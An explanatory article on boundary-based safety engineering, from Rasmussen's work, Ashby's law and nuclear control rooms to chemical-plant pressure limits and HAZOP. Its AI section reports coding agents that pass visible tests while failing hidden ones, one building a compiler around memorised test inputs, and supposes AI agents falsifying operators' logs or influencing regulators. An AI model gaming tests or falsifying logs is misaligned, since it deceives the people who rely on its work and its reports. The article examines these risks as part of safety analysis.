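# Keeping socio-technical systems within safe boundaries, from process safety to AI

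## What does it mean to keep a system within safe boundaries?

Keeping a system within safe boundaries is an approach to safety engineering in which the people responsible for a hazardous activity set limits that its operation must not cross, but leave open how the work is done within them. The older practice was to prescribe the correct sequence of actions and treat every departure from it as an error. The best-known statement of the boundary approach is *Risk management in a dynamic society*, by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997). His cases were industrial plants, ships and road transport, and other authors have since applied the idea to artificial intelligence.

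Driving shows the difference between prescribing actions and setting boundaries. An instructor could write out a journey in advance as a list of steering movements: hold the wheel straight for 200 metres, turn it a quarter to the left, straighten after three seconds. The list might work on an empty road if the car started from exactly the right spot, but a parked van or a start two metres too far back would make it useless. If the instructor instead tells the driver to stay on the road and clear of obstacles, the driver is free to choose almost all of the steering, yet the instruction applies at every moment of every journey.

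The list is a specification, which states in advance what a system or person is to do in each situation. The instruction to stay on the road is a constraint, a condition that nobody may violate but that leaves open how people do the work. Constraints mark out a safe operating envelope, the set of conditions within which a system can run without unacceptable risk of harm. The edge of the envelope is the boundary. The system's position at a given moment is its operating point, and the distance from there to a boundary is the margin.

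The same terms apply to a machine, such as a boiler whose shell may fail above 20 bar. At 14 bar, the operating point is inside the envelope with a margin of 6 bar, and the operator could have reached it with many combinations of fuel and water flow. A real plant also has limits on temperature, level and flow (the section on chemical plants covers how engineers set them), so its envelope has many sides. Mathematically, if S is the set of safe states and x(t) is the operating point at time t, the aim is to keep x(t) inside S for every t. A specification would instead fix the path x(t) or the actions meant to produce it.

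The psychologists J. J. Gibson and L. E. Crooks described driving in much this way in 1938. As Shavit (2026) recounts in *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions*, they used the term "field of safe travel" for all the routes open to a car with nothing in the way. They held that the field exists whether or not the driver is aware of it, and that skill lies in perceiving it correctly. They measured the margin by dividing the depth of the field by the car's minimum stopping distance. With 90 metres of clear road and a stopping distance of 45, the ratio is two; at a ratio of one, there is no margin left. According to *The Field of Safe Motion*, a paper by Johnson, Engström and Victor published by the driverless-car company Waymo, the idea stayed conceptual for almost ninety years. Their version calculates whether a collision-free escape route remains at any given moment, based on the driver's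 physical capabilities and the foreseeable actions of other road users.

A system's safety margin depends on the moves still available to it as well as on its surroundings. Shavit calculated the clearance for one car and one parking bay. With unlimited corrections, a driver can keep half a metre of clearance all the way into the bay, whether reversing in or driving in nose first. If the driver may switch between forward and reverse only once, reversing in still allows at least 0.44 metres, while driving in nose first allows less than 0.18.

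A socio-technical system consists of people, technology, organisations and rules that together produce an outcome none of them produces alone. Road traffic is an example, because safe traffic needs drivers, vehicles, a highway authority and a highway code. Many socio-technical systems are also complex adaptive systems, whose many parts change their behaviour in response to one another and to their surroundings. The essay *Complex systems are hard to control* gives two hallmarks of such systems: large-scale behaviour that observers cannot easily reduce to smaller-scale behaviour, and feedback loops in which the parts continually influence each other.

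People can adapt to a safety improvement in ways that undo it. In a footnote that the website Science Serving Society reproduces, Gibson and Crooks wrote that better brakes will not by themselves make driving safer, because the driver soon learns the new stopping distance and leaves the same relative margin as before. Rasmussen reported that people in industry also often compensated for local safety measures in ways nobody had predicted.

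### Following a plan and correcting by measurement

In open-loop control, a controller carries out a plan without checking the result along the way. In closed-loop control, the controller measures the actual state, compares it with the desired one, corrects, and measures again. *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung, 2000) illustrates the difference with an artillery shell and a target-seeking missile. An artillery crew calculates the shell's path from the distance and initial velocity, allows for wind and rain, and predicts where a moving target will be when the shell arrives. Any change after the shot makes the shell miss. A target-seeking missile tracks the target with a sensor and keeps adjusting its direction until it reaches the target, so the people planning the shot don't need to forecast the wind.

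The planner does need to know the missile's range, top speed and manoeuvrability, since feedback works only while the chase stays within those capabilities. Closed-loop control therefore requires advance knowledge of what the equipment can do, rather than a forecast of events. It also depends on good information. As Rasmussen put it, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." A driver in fog, for example, has the same brakes but sees the boundary much less clearly.

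Organisations use both open-loop and closed-loop control. Rasmussen classed the traditional company plan as open-loop. Managers base the plan on last year's results, then keep to it by correcting deviations from budgets and schedules. This method can handle only the disturbances that the planners predicted. His example of closed-loop control was just-in-time production, which follows customers' orders as they arrive.

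Feedback and constraints are separate ideas, though they are easily confused. A lane-keeping device that measures the car's position and steers it back to the centre line uses feedback, but it still treats any departure from one prescribed path as an error. Rasmussen proposed feedback about boundaries, which means measuring how much margin is left and acting when it shrinks. This gives people more freedom than a centre line does, but it requires more information, because somebody has to know where the boundary lies as well as where the system is.

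### From control rooms to legislatures

The idea grew out of nuclear research. Rasmussen joined the Danish Atomic Energy Commission's research establishment at Risø in 1956 and headed its Electronics Department from 1962 to 1987, according to a memorial tribute by Rouse, Sheridan and Pejtersen for the US National Academy of Engineering. The department supplied control equipment for other departments' experiments.

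Rasmussen later described the programme as having come full circle. It began with the design of control and safety systems for hazardous process plants. When the group compared its results with accident records, it found that the weak point was the interaction between people and machines, so the engineers took up psychology, error analysis and display design. *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979* (2001) reviews early studies from the programme, including the introduction of a prototype digital console in a research reactor. The group also asked control-room operators to think aloud as they made decisions. In *Human Factors Themes from the Legacy of Jens Rasmussen*, Andersen lists as one lesson of this work that the operator "completes the design of the technical system" and makes up for its shortcomings. This means that operators have to do more than follow the design.

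The group moved from studying operators to studying the people who prepare operators' work, then decision errors among managers, and finally law, because society uses regulation to influence how committed managers are to safety. The models borrowed from each discipline helped individual workers but did not explain how the whole system controlled a hazard or failed to. So the group returned to control theory, this time treating an entire adaptive society as the system to be controlled. This is Rasmussen's own account of his career, but *Reflecting on Jens Rasmussen's legacy*, a review of about thirty of his papers, describes a similar path.

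The result was a hierarchy that runs from the legislature down to the hazardous process. Each level passes instructions down and receives information from the level below.

| Level | What it passes down | What comes back up to it |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Laws | Safety reviews and accident analyses |
| Regulators and associations | Regulations | Incident reports |
| Company | Company policy | Operations reviews |
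| Management | Plans | Logs and work reports |
| Staff | Actions | Observations and data |
| Work and the hazardous process | | |

Outside pressures such as public opinion, market conditions, the education of the workforce and the pace of technical change act on every level. In Rasmussen's account, technology changes fastest, management structures change more slowly, and legislation changes slowest. He cited an estimate that US regulators typically need six to ten years to develop an adequate prescriptive rule. One answer to this delay was the "general duty clause" in American law, which requires every employer to provide a workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. The clause sets a constraint and leaves the details to the employer, who knows the workplace. Critics worried that such rules were too loose to enforce, and governments typically responded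 by requiring companies to document how they complied.

One of Rasmussen's accident maps traces an oil spill to causes at several levels. A truck went off the road and its tank ruptured, spilling oil into a drinking-water reservoir. The factors closest to the event were snowfall, a narrow passage, excessive speed, another truck blocking the way and a roadside boulder, without which the same skid might have ended in a ditch with the tank intact. At higher levels, the map lists the company's transport schedules, the road-maintenance budget, regulations on tank design and choice of route, and national transport policy. The driver's safe boundary therefore depended on decisions by people the driver had never met. Rasmussen thought this was typical, and that accidents arise when the side effects of several people's ordinary work combine.

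### Four premises, in a strong and a weak version

The view rests on four premises:

1. Nobody can fully specify in advance how a socio-technical system should behave.
2. Deviations from a plan are therefore the wrong target for safety work.
3. People can find the boundaries of safe operation and enforce them.
4. All of this holds for systems that contain AI.

The incompleteness of plans is a reason to judge deviations by their effect on the safety margin, not to ignore them. If a procedure cannot cover every situation, departing from it is not dangerous in itself, and it makes sense to follow Rasmussen and Svedung's recommendation to identify the boundaries, make them visible to decision-makers, and counteract the pressures that push operations towards them (discussed in the section on drift). But an incomplete procedure can still contain a step that keeps people alive, and a skipped check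 may be the first visible sign of a shrinking margin.

Rasmussen wrote that the success of the approach depends on whether people can find the boundaries, a question he left partly open. He thought analysts could use predictive risk analysis to state the preconditions of safe operation for power stations and process plants, which have stable structures and several layers of technical defence. For more loosely structured work, he called the same task "still a research issue".

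The extension to AI starts from the claim that an AI system is more than software. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) works from the assumption that design choices about the model or algorithm cannot make such a system safe on their own, because safety also depends on the context of use, the people affected and the institutions around them. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the glossary of the International AI Safety Report for leaving the user out of its definition of a "system", which covers only models combined with parts such as interfaces and content filters. *Closing the gaps*, from the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, draws on an analysis of fatal crashes that involved automated driving and similarly concludes that technical measures alone cannot bring the remaining risk down to a tolerable level. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025)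 extends the argument to laws that sort AI systems into risk classes. These laws depend on regulators being able to specify the risks beforehand, but much of the harm emerges later, from interactions among algorithms, users, markets and the rules themselves.

The points above concern the limits of specification and leave open whether anyone can locate the boundaries of an AI system, which is harder. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) attempts this by defining an "admissible" region with limits on four measured quantities: fairness, users' autonomy, the mental burden on them, and the quality of explanations. Monitoring and correction are supposed to keep the system inside that region as data and users change. A boiler is also kept within measured limits, but the pressure at which its shell fails doesn't depend on anyone's decision. Policymakers choose the fairness threshold, and crossing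 it need not coincide with any sudden change in harm.

AI also differs from a boiler in that it could act on its controllers. The essay *Engineering a safer world* applies to AI the work of Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor of safety engineering whose book has the same title. In this account, a safety controller needs to sense, understand, decide and act, and should apply only enough constraint to maintain safety, without dictating what the controlled process does. Rasmussen's hazardous process could not act on the hierarchy that controlled it, but capable AI agents could in principle act on any level, for instance by falsifying the logs that their operators rely on or by influencing the regulators above them.

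The meaning of each premise depends on one's view of specification. The strong view is that specification is wasted effort, because real conditions always include something the plan didn't anticipate. The weak view is that specification is useful and often necessary but never sufficient, so boundaries have to protect against whatever it leaves out.

Rasmussen's own text supports the weak version. He accepted that top-down prescription "may be effective in a stable society", and that detailed task analysis is useful where a technical system tightly controls what people do. He objected to relying on either during rapid change. His alternative also uses specifications. He wrote that once society has accepted a plant based on a risk analysis, the assumptions of that analysis become specifications for managing the plant's risk. Likewise, the first step of Rasmussen and Svedung's strategy is to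 keep operations within the "design envelope", the preconditions for safe operation that the designers laid down. People also write boundaries down in advance, but a boundary is far shorter than a list of every correct action, which is most of its advantage.

The record of safety management also counts against the view that it is futile. *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation, examined accidents and safety practice in aviation, road transport, healthcare and other fields. It found that long-term management and governance had brought sustained falls in accident and fatality rates in some of these fields, and that existing controls, in both design and operation, were effective where people used them. It also found that systems were growing more complex and interconnected faster than engineering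 methods could keep up, and named AI as one of the causes.

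## Why can behaviour not be fully specified in advance?

A goal rarely determines how to reach it. An operator told to switch a cooling circuit from pump A to pump B before the end of the shift can do it at two o'clock or at five, and can start B before or after stopping A. Engineers call such choices degrees of freedom. Rasmussen held that workers have many degrees of freedom in every work situation, even when they meet the objective in full.

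To turn the task into a list of steps, whoever writes the procedure has to make these choices in advance, using criteria that seem rational to someone who will not be there. The writer cannot foresee every local circumstance, such as a valve that sticks or a colleague who is off sick. The writer also tends to consider each task in isolation, while the operator has several in progress at once, each of which limits the choices in the others. The choices multiply at each level down an organisation, because each level can carry out its instructions in several ways. If an objective passes through four levels and each has three ways of meeting it, there are 81 combinations.

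Rasmussen concluded that people practically never follow rules, laws and instructions to the letter. He pointed to civil servants who strike by working strictly to rule. Such strikes disrupt work, which shows that the rules don't describe the job completely and that normal output depends on judgement nobody has written down. The disruption is weaker evidence about safety, because a slower office could also be more careful.

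The argument also matters for accident investigation. If departures from the rules are routine, investigators can nearly always find somebody who broke a rule shortly before an accident. Rasmussen thought it no wonder that reviews name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80 per cent of cases. But people make many of the same departures on days when nothing goes wrong, so finding one does not explain the accident. (The section on drift looks at departures from procedure at the Texas City refinery.)

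### How nuclear operators use their instructions

Nuclear control rooms are a demanding test of this argument, because few workplaces have more detailed procedures. Rasmussen cited studies in which operators modified their instructions even there. *Safety implications of cultural and cognitive issues in nuclear power plant operation* (Carvalho, dos Santos and Vidal, 2006) summarises how operators in Canadian plants changed prescribed set-points and alarm levels to make monitoring easier. A related field study, *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, followed eleven operators for about 88 hours and found that they regulated their workload to keep it manageable.

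Carvalho and his co-authors watched five crews from one plant for 40 hours, including 16 in a simulator. In normal operation, a foreman read each instruction aloud and the operators carried it out. This stopped working when the documents disagreed. Before one startup, the procedure for a leak test required the crew to disconnect a pump electrically, although the pump was off and its output valve was closed and locked. If the crew had disconnected it, they would have had to repeat an eight-hour pump test that the plant had completed the day before. Different groups of specialists had written the operation manual, the test procedure and the work plan at different times. After about twenty minutes of discussion and a check of the engineering diagrams, the crew left the pump connected.

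Another departure from procedure went badly. The plan for a reactor shutdown called for instrument tests at 23:30, right after the reactor stopped, but the test procedure required a cold reactor, which meant waiting at least six hours. Neither document gave a reason. The supervisor asked a technician which conditions the tests actually needed, got no clear answer, and let the tests go ahead. Alarms sounded, and the crew broke another rule to silence them. The test signals also caused false stoppages in the system that removes leftover heat from the reactor, and an operator said the crew could not tell these from real faults. The supervisor halted the tests at 2 a.m., tried again at 4, and gave up at 5:15.

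The crew in the leak test had studied the plant's condition before skipping a step, whereas nobody in the shutdown had worked out what the cold-reactor requirement was for. Carvalho and colleagues argue that when procedures omit their reasons, operators have to reason harder, often when they are busiest. Their study covers one plant and a handful of incidents, so it shows how operators come to depart from procedures, but not how often they do or whether this makes plants safer overall.

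Employers may also expect operators both to follow procedures strictly and to use their own judgement, even when the two are incompatible. During a simulated accident, a crew followed its emergency procedure and set the pressure to 80 bar. The instructor interrupted to say that they should have checked a graph of pressure against temperature first, although the procedure did not require this. The operators answered that they would be in trouble if they did not follow procedures. According to *Empirical Insights on Operators' Procedure Following Behavior in Nuclear Power Plants*, operators are officially expected to follow emergency procedures "strictly (but not blindly)", which leaves them to decide when following a procedure strictly would mean following it blindly.

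In the largest of these studies, *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) analysed 38 runs of two difficult emergencies on simulators at two American plants. One version involved a leak that had a relevant procedure, but the rules for moving between procedures did not always lead crews to it. Most crews continued with the prescribed steps while using diagrams and alarm printouts to search for the leak themselves.

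Crews' judgement did not always fill the gaps in procedures. In another scenario, a caution note allowed crews to switch on a safety system if conditions "degraded". Most crews did not recognise that they had this discretion, and most let conditions worsen until they reached a threshold that came with an explicit instruction. In each scenario, at least one crew, about a tenth of those tested, struggled to find the source of the problem and deal with it. Roth and colleagues' findings support Rasmussen's claim that procedures leave gaps, but they also show why operators need clear thresholds.

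### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Rasmussen's argument is about what procedure writers can know. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a limit that applies even when everyone knows everything relevant. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he imagined a game between a source of disturbances and a regulator. The disturbance comes first, the regulator sees it and chooses a response, and a table known to both gives the outcome. Ashby considered tables in which no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances.

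A water tank can serve as an example. A delivery raises the level by a whole number of centimetres, from 0 to 11, so there are 12 possible disturbances. The operator sees the delivery and can then drain 0, 1, 2 or 3 centimetres, which makes four responses. The operator's best policy for keeping the number of final levels small is:

| Delivery raises the level by (cm) | Operator drains (cm) | Final rise (cm) |
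|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 0 |
| 4, 5, 6 or 7 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 4 |
| 8, 9, 10 or 11 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 8 |

No policy can produce fewer than three final levels. Each response leads to a given level from only one size of delivery, so four responses can bring at most four deliveries to the same level, and 12 divided by 4 is 3. In general, with *r* disturbances and *c* responses, at least *r*/*c* outcomes remain. Ashby also wrote the law with variety measured in logarithms:

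V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

For the tank, using base-2 logarithms, this is 3.58 − 2 = 1.58, the logarithm of 3. If the operator always drains the same amount, as a fixed list of steps would require, nothing is subtracted and all 12 outcomes remain possible.

After eight of the 12 deliveries, the operator therefore cannot obey an order to return the water exactly to its original mark. The operator can always obey an order to let it rise no more than 8 centimetres. Holding one exact outcome would take at least 12 responses, while staying within a set of three acceptable outcomes may take only four. This is the formal reason why a boundary is easier for a controller to meet than an exact target. The boundary also leaves the operator some choice, since any of the four responses is acceptable after a delivery of 5 centimetres.

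The law gives a minimum, which a real system may not reach. If the tank overflows at anything above 7 centimetres, a delivery of 11 centimetres will make it overflow, because the operator can drain only 3. The set of acceptable outcomes has to include some that the available responses can reach.

Passive protection reduces the variety a controller needs. Ashby's example was the tortoise's shell, which turns many different blows and bites into a negligible disturbance without any decision by the tortoise. With 12 disturbances and four responses, the minimum number of outcomes would fall from three to one if each response gave the same outcome for three different disturbances. For this reason, Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* warns against a popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces.

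The three rows above completely specify the tank operator's job, so Ashby's law does not prove that full specification is impossible. The rows are complete because I listed every delivery in advance, and Rasmussen argued that nobody can make such a list for a real workplace.

### AI systems that meet the letter of an objective

A specification leaves gaps, which are filled by whoever does the work. Experienced operators mostly try to fill them as intended, but an AI system may fill them according to whatever its developers measure. Researchers use the terms specification gaming and reward hacking for cases where a system satisfies the stated objective but misses the purpose behind it.

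*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured it in coding agents, AI systems that write and revise software with little supervision. Its 30 tasks ranged from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests that checked features one at a time. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might require both in one query. The specification required such combinations, and a reference program passed every test. The measure was the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

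Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but gaps remained between scores on the visible and hidden tests. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. The gap among the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

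Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. A program that handles two features separately but fails when they are combined may simply be poor work, and the finding that weaker models had larger gaps fits that explanation. That excuse is much harder to make for an agent that was asked for a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) and produced 2,900 lines built around a table of memorised test inputs.

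The written specification in these tasks was adequate, but the tests checked only part of it, so better specifications alone would not have helped. The same problem applies to boundaries, because an agent that optimises against a measured limit can satisfy the measurement without staying safe. Developers can also restrict an agent's permissions, which the section on AI systems in use covers.

Sometimes behaviour cannot be fully specified because people have not agreed on what the system should do. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) distinguish uncertainty about a standard, which a system could in principle reduce by learning, from the absence of any agreed standard. If the people affected by a welfare algorithm disagree about what would make it safe or fair, they have to deliberate, because more precise mathematics will not resolve the disagreement.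 The result may need revising when people object.

### Where specification works

Checklists and standard procedures can contribute to safety without fully specifying behaviour. They are part of the long-term safety management that McDermid and colleagues found has reduced accident rates in several fields. A pre-flight checklist helps because people forget things, even things they know well. It lists a few conditions that must hold before take-off, whatever the weather or destination, rather than telling the pilot how to fly the whole journey.

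A checklist still depends on the conditions in which people use it. Carvalho's group counted 30 phone calls to one reactor operator in the two hours around the start of a shutdown, about 40 per cent of them unrelated to running the plant. An operator who breaks off halfway down a list to answer the phone can easily resume at the wrong line.

Nuclear emergency procedures are far more detailed than a checklist, but their designers reduced the need for foresight by making them symptom-based, so that crews respond to what the instruments show. Crews can restore cooling or pressure control without first working out what caused the accident, so the designers do not have to predict every cause. The leak in the simulator study shows that this method also has gaps, though smaller ones than a procedure written for one expected accident.

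Formal verification of software is a stronger counterexample. A computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every permitted input, including inputs nobody has thought of. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* that the project automatically converted existing tests into formal specifications, and that Claude found hundreds of bugs the tests had missed and prepared fixes for them. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof.

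These results show that specification can be worth the effort, but their scope is limited. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. Within that scope, the program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A program that ignored its input and stopped immediately would also meet that requirement.

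OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, conforms to its published standard. People could specify the intended behaviour in detail because they had invented the format, and conditions such as weather or staff fatigue do not change what it requires. Most socio-technical systems have no comparable specification. Even for software, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to writing specifications and choosing assumptions, since a proof covers only its own model and specification. They write for a company that sells verification, but Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, an independent and generally optimistic account, also notes that verified systems can still have bugs.

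The pre-flight checklist and the no-crash proof succeed for a similar reason. Each states a condition that should hold in every case, so its author does not need to list the cases or choose the right action for each, and somebody can check whether the condition holds. The zlib proof has to establish much more, which is possible because the problem is closed. Specification therefore works best where the situation is narrow enough to describe completely, or where the requirement is short enough to stay the same when the situation changes.

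A requirement of the latter sort is a boundary, so a boundary is a partial specification. It rules out unsafe behaviour but does not ensure that the system does its job. The programmer Hillel Wayne gives an example in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026), on a language for describing and checking software designs. A designer can require that no more than one traffic light at a junction is green at any time. This rule leaves the timing of the lights open, but lights that stayed red for ever would satisfy it, so the designer also has to require that each light eventually turns green.

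People who set boundaries can misjudge local conditions, just as people who write procedures can. During the reactor shutdown that Carvalho's group observed, the crew switched off two of the four main cooling pumps, as the procedure required. Pressure rose from 33 to 36 bar, past an automatic safety limit of 34, and the control system interrupted cooling by blocking one of the three circuits that were removing heat from the reactor. The operators considered bypassing the limit at the circuit breaker, but instead used a water spray to lower the pressure by about 2 bar, which restored the circuit. They complied with the limit without knowing whether it was set correctly, which was for the plant's designers and regulator to determine.

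## How does a chemical plant stay within its limits?

Engineers surround the normal operating conditions of a chemical process with several limits, one outside another, and attach a different response to each. Take a steel reactor in which chemicals react under pressure and give off heat, while cooling water carries the heat away. If the cooling weakens, temperature and pressure rise. The pressure limits might look like this, with illustrative figures in bar above atmospheric pressure:

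| Pressure (bar) | Limit | What determines the number | Response when pressure passes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | Normal range | Product quality, ease of operation, safety | The control system adjusts cooling and feed |
| 7 | Alarm | The time an operator needs before the trip | The operator looks for the fault and corrects it |
| 8 | Automatic trip | The time the equipment needs to act | Feed stops and cooling opens fully |
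| 9 | Safe upper limit | The room the company leaves below the design limit | Emergency shutdown, if it has not already begun |
| 10 | Relief valve and maximum allowable working pressure | Strength of the steel, wall thickness, required safety factor | The valve opens and vents the contents |
| About 35 | Expected bursting pressure | Strength of the steel and wall thickness | The vessel ruptures |

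Suppose a cooling valve sticks half shut and the pressure climbs by 0.1 bar a minute. An alarm at 7 bar gives the operator ten minutes to find the fault before the trip at 8 bar. The trip is an automatic shutdown in which a sensor detects high pressure and a controller stops the feed. In a runaway reaction, heat speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat, and the pressure might climb by 2 bar a minute. The operator would have 30 seconds between alarm and trip, too little time to diagnose the fault. A trip that takes 15 seconds to work would still stop the rise at about 8.5 bar. The alarm therefore protects only against slow faults, and engineers need to know how fast each fault develops before they can set either limit.

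The safe upper limit is partly a matter of judgement. According to *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, an article by two safety consultants in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, some processes have a buffer between the safe limit and the worst consequences, but in many others harm becomes possible at the limit.

Many variables, including temperature, also need a lower limit. Carbon steel is brittle when cold and toughens as it warms, typically over a range of about 55 °C. For some grades, room temperature falls within that range (Yukawa, 1990, *Guidelines for Pressure Vessel Safety Assessment*). A cracked vessel can therefore break when cold at a pressure it would withstand when warm.

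### The relief valve and the steel

A typical relief valve is held shut by a spring until the pressure of the contents forces it open, so it needs no sensor, electricity or operator. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Overpressure Protection Evaluation Guide* (2025) shows how to choose a valve for a water system with four pumps. The system normally runs at 5.2 bar, and its maximum allowable pressure is 6.9 bar. If someone closes the valves downstream, the pumps push against a blocked pipe and the pressure can reach 9.3 bar. The relief valve must therefore open at 6.9 bar or below and pass at least 121 litres a minute, which is what the pumps still deliver at that pressure. The guide selects a valve rated at 151 litres a minute. A much larger valve could open and close rapidly until it fails.

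A relief valve opens at the same pressure whatever caused the rise, but the size it needs to be depends on the cause. In another of LANL's examples, a nitrogen cylinder at 156 bar feeds equipment that can take only 3.4 bar, through a pressure-reducing regulator. If one model of regulator fails open, it lets through about 780 litres of gas a minute, well within the capacity of a relief valve that can pass 1,500. A regulator with a wider opening lets through 2,330 litres a minute when it fails open, which is more than the same valve can pass. The designer can add a second valve, or fit a narrow orifice that restricts the flow to about 1,090 litres a minute. The orifice is passive protection, like the tortoise's shell in Ashby's example.

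The maximum allowable pressure comes from the strength of the wall. In a thin-walled cylinder, the stress in the steel is

stress = pressure × radius ÷ wall thickness

The American design code caps this stress at a fraction of the steel's tensile strength, the stress at which it breaks. In 1990, when Yukawa wrote, the fraction was one quarter. The code committee raised it in 1999 by cutting the safety factor from 4 to 3.5, a change for which WRC's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998), a bulletin from the Welding Research Council, gave the technical case. (The code also has a second cap, based on the stress at which steel deforms permanently, but for most steels of this kind the first is lower.)

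If the reactor in the table has a radius of 1.4 metres, a wall of 10 millimetres and a tensile strength of 490 megapascals, the cap is 490 ÷ 3.5 = 140 megapascals. That allows a pressure of 140 × 10 ÷ 1,400 = 1 megapascal, or 10 bar. The vessel should burst at about 35 bar, and the margin between the two pressures is a decision. Under the older factor of 4, the official limit would have been 8.75 bar, although the vessel would burst at the same pressure.

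That distance has to cover whatever the simple formula leaves out, such as welds, pipe connections and cracks, as well as the overshoot while a relief valve is discharging. For pressure vessels on ships, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protective devices (modifies UG–125)* (2011) limits this overshoot to 10 per cent above the maximum pressure, except in a fire or similar unexpected heating. The same limit for the reactor would be 11 bar.

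### Integrity operating windows

A vessel weakens as its wall corrodes, so designers add extra thickness. If the reactor has 3 millimetres to spare and loses 0.15 millimetres a year, the allowance lasts 20 years. If hotter or more acidic contents raise the loss to 1 millimetre a year, it lasts three years. The pressure gauge could read 5.5 bar throughout, even as the boundary moved towards the operating point.

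According to Yukawa, the design code had no rules for maintaining the safety margin in service, apart from the corrosion allowance. Cracks had been found in 30 to 50 per cent of the vessels inspected in several types of service.

Integrity operating windows set limits on the conditions that damage equipment. The American Petroleum Institute issued its recommended practice for them in 2014. Caserta (2020), in *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management*, lists the practice's three categories of limits. Crossing a critical limit causes rapid deterioration, typically within hours or days. Crossing a standard limit causes damage over weeks or months, and informational limits are used to track long-term damage. Caserta points out that damage inside the window is predictable but not necessarily slow.

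How quickly operators must respond depends on which zone the equipment is in. *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment* (Hall, 2024) describes a green zone for normal running and a yellow zone, where the equipment's life may shorten but there is no immediate danger. In the yellow zone, staff watch more closely and bring in the integrity engineers. In the orange zone, they must return the equipment to normal at once, and an engineer should assess whether it is still fit for service. Hall, who advises plants on integrity operating window (IOW) programmes, has found that sites often define the windows without setting up a full programme to manage them, and that the programmes they do set up tend to lapse.

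### The US process safety rule

American law requires companies to set safe limits but lets them choose the numbers. The federal rule *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119) applies to processes that hold more than a threshold quantity of a dangerous substance, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine or 10,000 pounds of many flammable liquids. The employer must record safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and evaluate the consequences of going outside them, including the effects on workers.

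A team must then analyse the hazards of the process. The team must include at least one employee with experience of that process, and a team must update the analysis at least every five years. Employers must also write operating procedures that give the operating limits, the consequences of deviating from them and the steps to correct a deviation.

Under guidance attached to the rule, an operator "must have the flexibility to maintain safe operation within the established parameters". This resembles Rasmussen's idea of freedom within boundaries. Running the plant outside these parameters requires review and approval through a written procedure called management of change.

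The rule also applies this procedure to equipment, and the nitrogen regulator shows why. If a fitter replaces a worn regulator with one that has a wider opening, the new part may work perfectly and no gauge will show a difference, but the relief valve will now be too small. Before such a change, the employer must set out its technical basis, its effect on safety, any changes to procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. Workers whose jobs the change affects must be trained in it before start-up. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", a part that meets the original design specification. It does cover temporary changes, which have caused a number of catastrophes, according to the guidance.

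A plant can have written limits that are of little use to its operators. Employers have to audit their compliance every three years, and older plants had completed seven to nine audits by the time of Chemical Processing's review. Auditors were still finding plants with one set of limits where the rule calls for two, one for normal operation and one for safety. Some plants used their alarm settings as limits, although many of those settings protected product quality. Others listed "lifting" the relief valve as the consequence of high pressure, when the worst consequence is a ruptured vessel. A large process may need hundreds of limits, and some of the original design information for older plants may no longer exist.

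### Searching for deviations with a HAZOP study

The rule lists several acceptable methods of hazard analysis. One is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which a team divides the plant into sections and states what the designers intended each section to do. The team then combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than" with variables such as flow, pressure and temperature. For each combination that makes sense, it asks what could cause the deviation, what would follow and which safeguards exist. For the reactor, part of the record might read:

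| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less cooling-water flow | Valve sticks half shut | Pressure rises, possible runaway | Alarm, trip, relief valve |
| More feed | Flow controller fails | Reaction releases heat faster than cooling removes it | Alarm, trip, relief valve |
| Reverse flow of feed | Feed pump stops while the reactor is under pressure | Hot contents enter the feed tank | Non-return valve |
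| Other than the intended feed | Supplier delivers the wrong chemical | Unknown reaction | Test before unloading |

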